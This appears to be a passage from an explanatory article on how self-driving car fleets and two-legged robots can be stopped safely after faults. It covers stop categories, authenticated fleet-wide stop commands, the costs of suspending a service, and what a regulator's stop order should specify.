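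When equipment fails, a self-driving car has to choose the safest stopping place it can reach with the equipment that still works. If it loses one camera, it may be able to leave the freeway. If the main computer fails, a simpler backup may only be able to steer it to the shoulder. If it can't reach the shoulder, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best choice. A permit that requires only "a minimal risk condition" would allow a company to let its cars stop in the lane much too often.

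Pulling over isn't always safer than stopping in place. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it moved toward the roadside after a collision, when it should have stayed still. The software has to identify why the car is stopping before it chooses where, and the fault that caused the stop may also affect that judgement.

Stopping in a poor place is more dangerous when many cars do it at once. According to an analysis by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, cited in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, a stop that is safe for one car can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars do the same. Several stalled cars may close every route to a hospital, rather than just one lane. California's new immobilisation reports include a question about whether several cars from the same maker stopped simultaneously, so officials should at least be able to tell a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan from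 a series of unrelated breakdowns.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Engineers who design factory machines use three stop categories from the international standard IEC 60204-1. The categories differ in what happens to the motors' power supply.

| Category | What happens | Robot arm bolted to the floor | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut at once | Brakes hold the joints, though the arm may drop a load | May fall |
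| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut | Slows down along its path before the brakes take over | Can crouch or sit first, if it can still balance |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | Holds its position | Can stay standing, but its motors could still move it |

An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power cut. Cutting the power works even if the software has gone wrong. It is also fairly safe for most fixed arms, since the brakes engage without electricity and the base can't topple.

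A two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts their power can make it fall. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 16 miles per hour. A real fall would be different because the joints would probably fold, but it could still hurt anyone within reach. A worker who presses the stop button because the robot has grabbed a colleague could bring it down on both of them.

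Category 1 looks like the better choice for most faults. In 2025 Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, announced a category 1 stop for its robot Digit. But a controlled crouch needs working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot would then need an immediate power cut as a backup and enough empty space around it to fall. A robot that locks its joints halfway through a step can still tip over.

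The right stop also depends on the job. A hard fall is acceptable for a robot carrying an empty box, though the robot may need repairs. A robot helping a patient out of bed should stay powered and keep supporting the patient until a nurse takes over. An assessor can't approve the emergency stop without knowing what the robot will be doing when someone presses it.

### Commands that stop a whole fleet

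A company that finds a dangerous fault needs to be able to send a command to all its cars quickly. That command could repeat the Wuhan incident if someone sends it by mistake, or if every car responds by braking on the spot.

Anyone who steals an employee's password might be able to stop thousands of vehicles remotely. Cars should accept only commands with a digital signature that proves who sent them, and each command should carry a time and a serial number so that an attacker can't record one and resend it. A company can also require two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, while letting any assistant stop a single car. The second approval might take a minute, which seems worthwhile for a stop that affects a whole city, provided enough authorised people are on duty at night. The most useful protection may be to limit what the command can do. If it can only tell cars to pull over safely,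 a thief can interrupt the service but can't make every car brake on a freeway.

A stop command can't reach a car that has no connection, but if every car stopped as soon as it lost contact, a brief network failure would halt the fleet. A better arrangement is to require each car to renew its permission to drive, for example every 30 minutes. A car that can't renew takes no new passengers, finishes its trip if that is short, and parks. At an average of 20 miles per hour, a car that misses a stop command would travel at most 10 miles before its permission expired. A shorter period would stop a dangerous car sooner but would turn more network failures into mass stoppages.

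Stopping a whole fleet at once takes a lot of parking space. At 6 metres each, 1,000 cars need 6 kilometres of kerb, and if they all try to park at the same time, they will head for the same few gaps. The company can park them in groups, starting with those nearest the danger, and reserve spaces away from fire stations, bus lanes and bridges. It also needs crews to collect the cars that can't reach a space. If ten crews each take half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours. A company that plans for one breakdown at a time will have far too few crews when a shared fault stops the fleet.

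Some faults are dangerous enough to justify a hard stop despite the risks of stopping. If the cars can no longer recognise pedestrians, every extra minute of driving puts people at risk, and pulling over may take the cars across the edge of a crowded pavement. The company should decide in advance which faults call for immediate braking, because nobody will have time to debate it during an emergency.

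### What a long suspension costs

A suspension also causes problems after the last car has parked, because passengers need another way to travel and some will use human-driven cars.

If a fleet of 3,000 Waymo cars, each driving 100 miles a day, stopped for 30 days and human drivers replaced all 9 million miles, there would be about 11 more injury crashes at the rates Teoh and colleagues found, which put Waymo at about a fifth of the human rate. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.1 expected deaths over that distance, so the pause would add about 0.1 deaths even if the robotaxis never killed anyone. Both increases would probably be smaller, because some passengers would walk or take a train.

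A regulator shouldn't suspend a whole fleet for every fault. By the same figures, suspension reduces injuries only if the fault makes the cars more than five times as dangerous as usual, since otherwise they are still safer than the drivers who would replace them. A narrower restriction, such as Waymo's freeway ban, often limits the danger without stopping the whole service.

Delaying the technology everywhere for years would do far more harm. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at the 2025 rate about 36,000 people die in crashes annually. If self-driving cars could do a tenth of that driving at half the death rate, each year of delay would result in about 1,800 more deaths.

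Kalra and a RAND colleague, David Groves, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing sales of self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied in how fast the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The early cars save some people immediately, and experience on the road may help engineers improve them sooner.

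That conclusion depends on the cars being safer when they go on sale, and on people continuing to use them after early crashes. A regulator would find it very hard to confirm even the first condition. Showing that a fleet causes 10% fewer deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra and Paddock's earlier report. In practice, a rule that allows cars on the road once they are 10% safer would allow cars that the regulator only believes are safer, and some of them might be worse than human drivers.

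Critics of the argument also object that the people harmed are not the people who benefit. Suppose self-driving cars reduce a city's annual road deaths from 100 to 90, but 30 of the 90 are people whom a human driver would not have hit. The cars have saved 40 people and killed 30 others. The lower total is a strong reason to allow the cars, but it is a weak justification to the families of those 30 if the company knew about the fault and kept the cars running. Patients accept a similar trade-off when they take a medicine with rare side effects, but they can usually refuse it.

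Another reply is that lost trust may delay the technology longer than a pause would. The evidence is suggestive. After one company's cars stopped, China froze new permits for the whole industry for about three months. Cruise kept operating after its August 2023 problems and lost its driverless service for good after the October crash. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. But people don't always act as they tell pollsters, and a long, unexplained suspension could itself convince them that the cars are dangerous.

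The RAND argument is therefore a good reason not to demand near-perfect cars before anyone may use them, but it is a weak objection to a short, limited halt after a specific failure. Few additional people would die during such a halt, and the company can use the time to find the cause.

### What a stop order should specify

An order to "cease operations", with no further detail, leaves the company to decide whether cars stop where they are, finish their trips or return to their depots. Officials and companies can settle much of this in advance. The table shows what an order for a citywide power cut might contain.

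| Part of the order | What it needs to settle | Example for a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which cars, software versions, roads and conditions it covers | All driverless cars in the blacked-out districts; no new trips into them |
| Manner | How urgently cars stop, and what happens to passengers | Clear the junction, then pull over in groups; let passengers out only where it is safe |
| Place | Where cars may wait, and which places they must keep clear | Legal kerb space and agreed car parks, away from fire stations, bus lanes and tram tracks |
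| Restart | What the company must show, to whom, and how service returns | Signals working again, or proof that cars can cross dark junctions without a backlog of requests; a small fleet first |

The scope of a stop order should depend on what officials know about the cause. If only a newer software version has the fault, cars with the older version can keep running. When nobody knows the cause, a broad order is reasonable at first, but it should have a review date by which officials must narrow it or explain why they haven't.

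An order to stop a robot has to cover its load and its posture. For example, an order to a warehouse might require staff to let each humanoid put down its box, sit and then switch off, in a marked area where a fall can't hit anyone. It might allow staff to cut the power immediately only if someone is in danger.

Conditions for restarting should address the failure that led to the halt. After Wuhan, a useful condition would have been for Baidu to publicly cut the connection to a group of cars and show that they all cleared the road without help. A mileage requirement would have shown much less, because the cars could drive for months without losing their connection.
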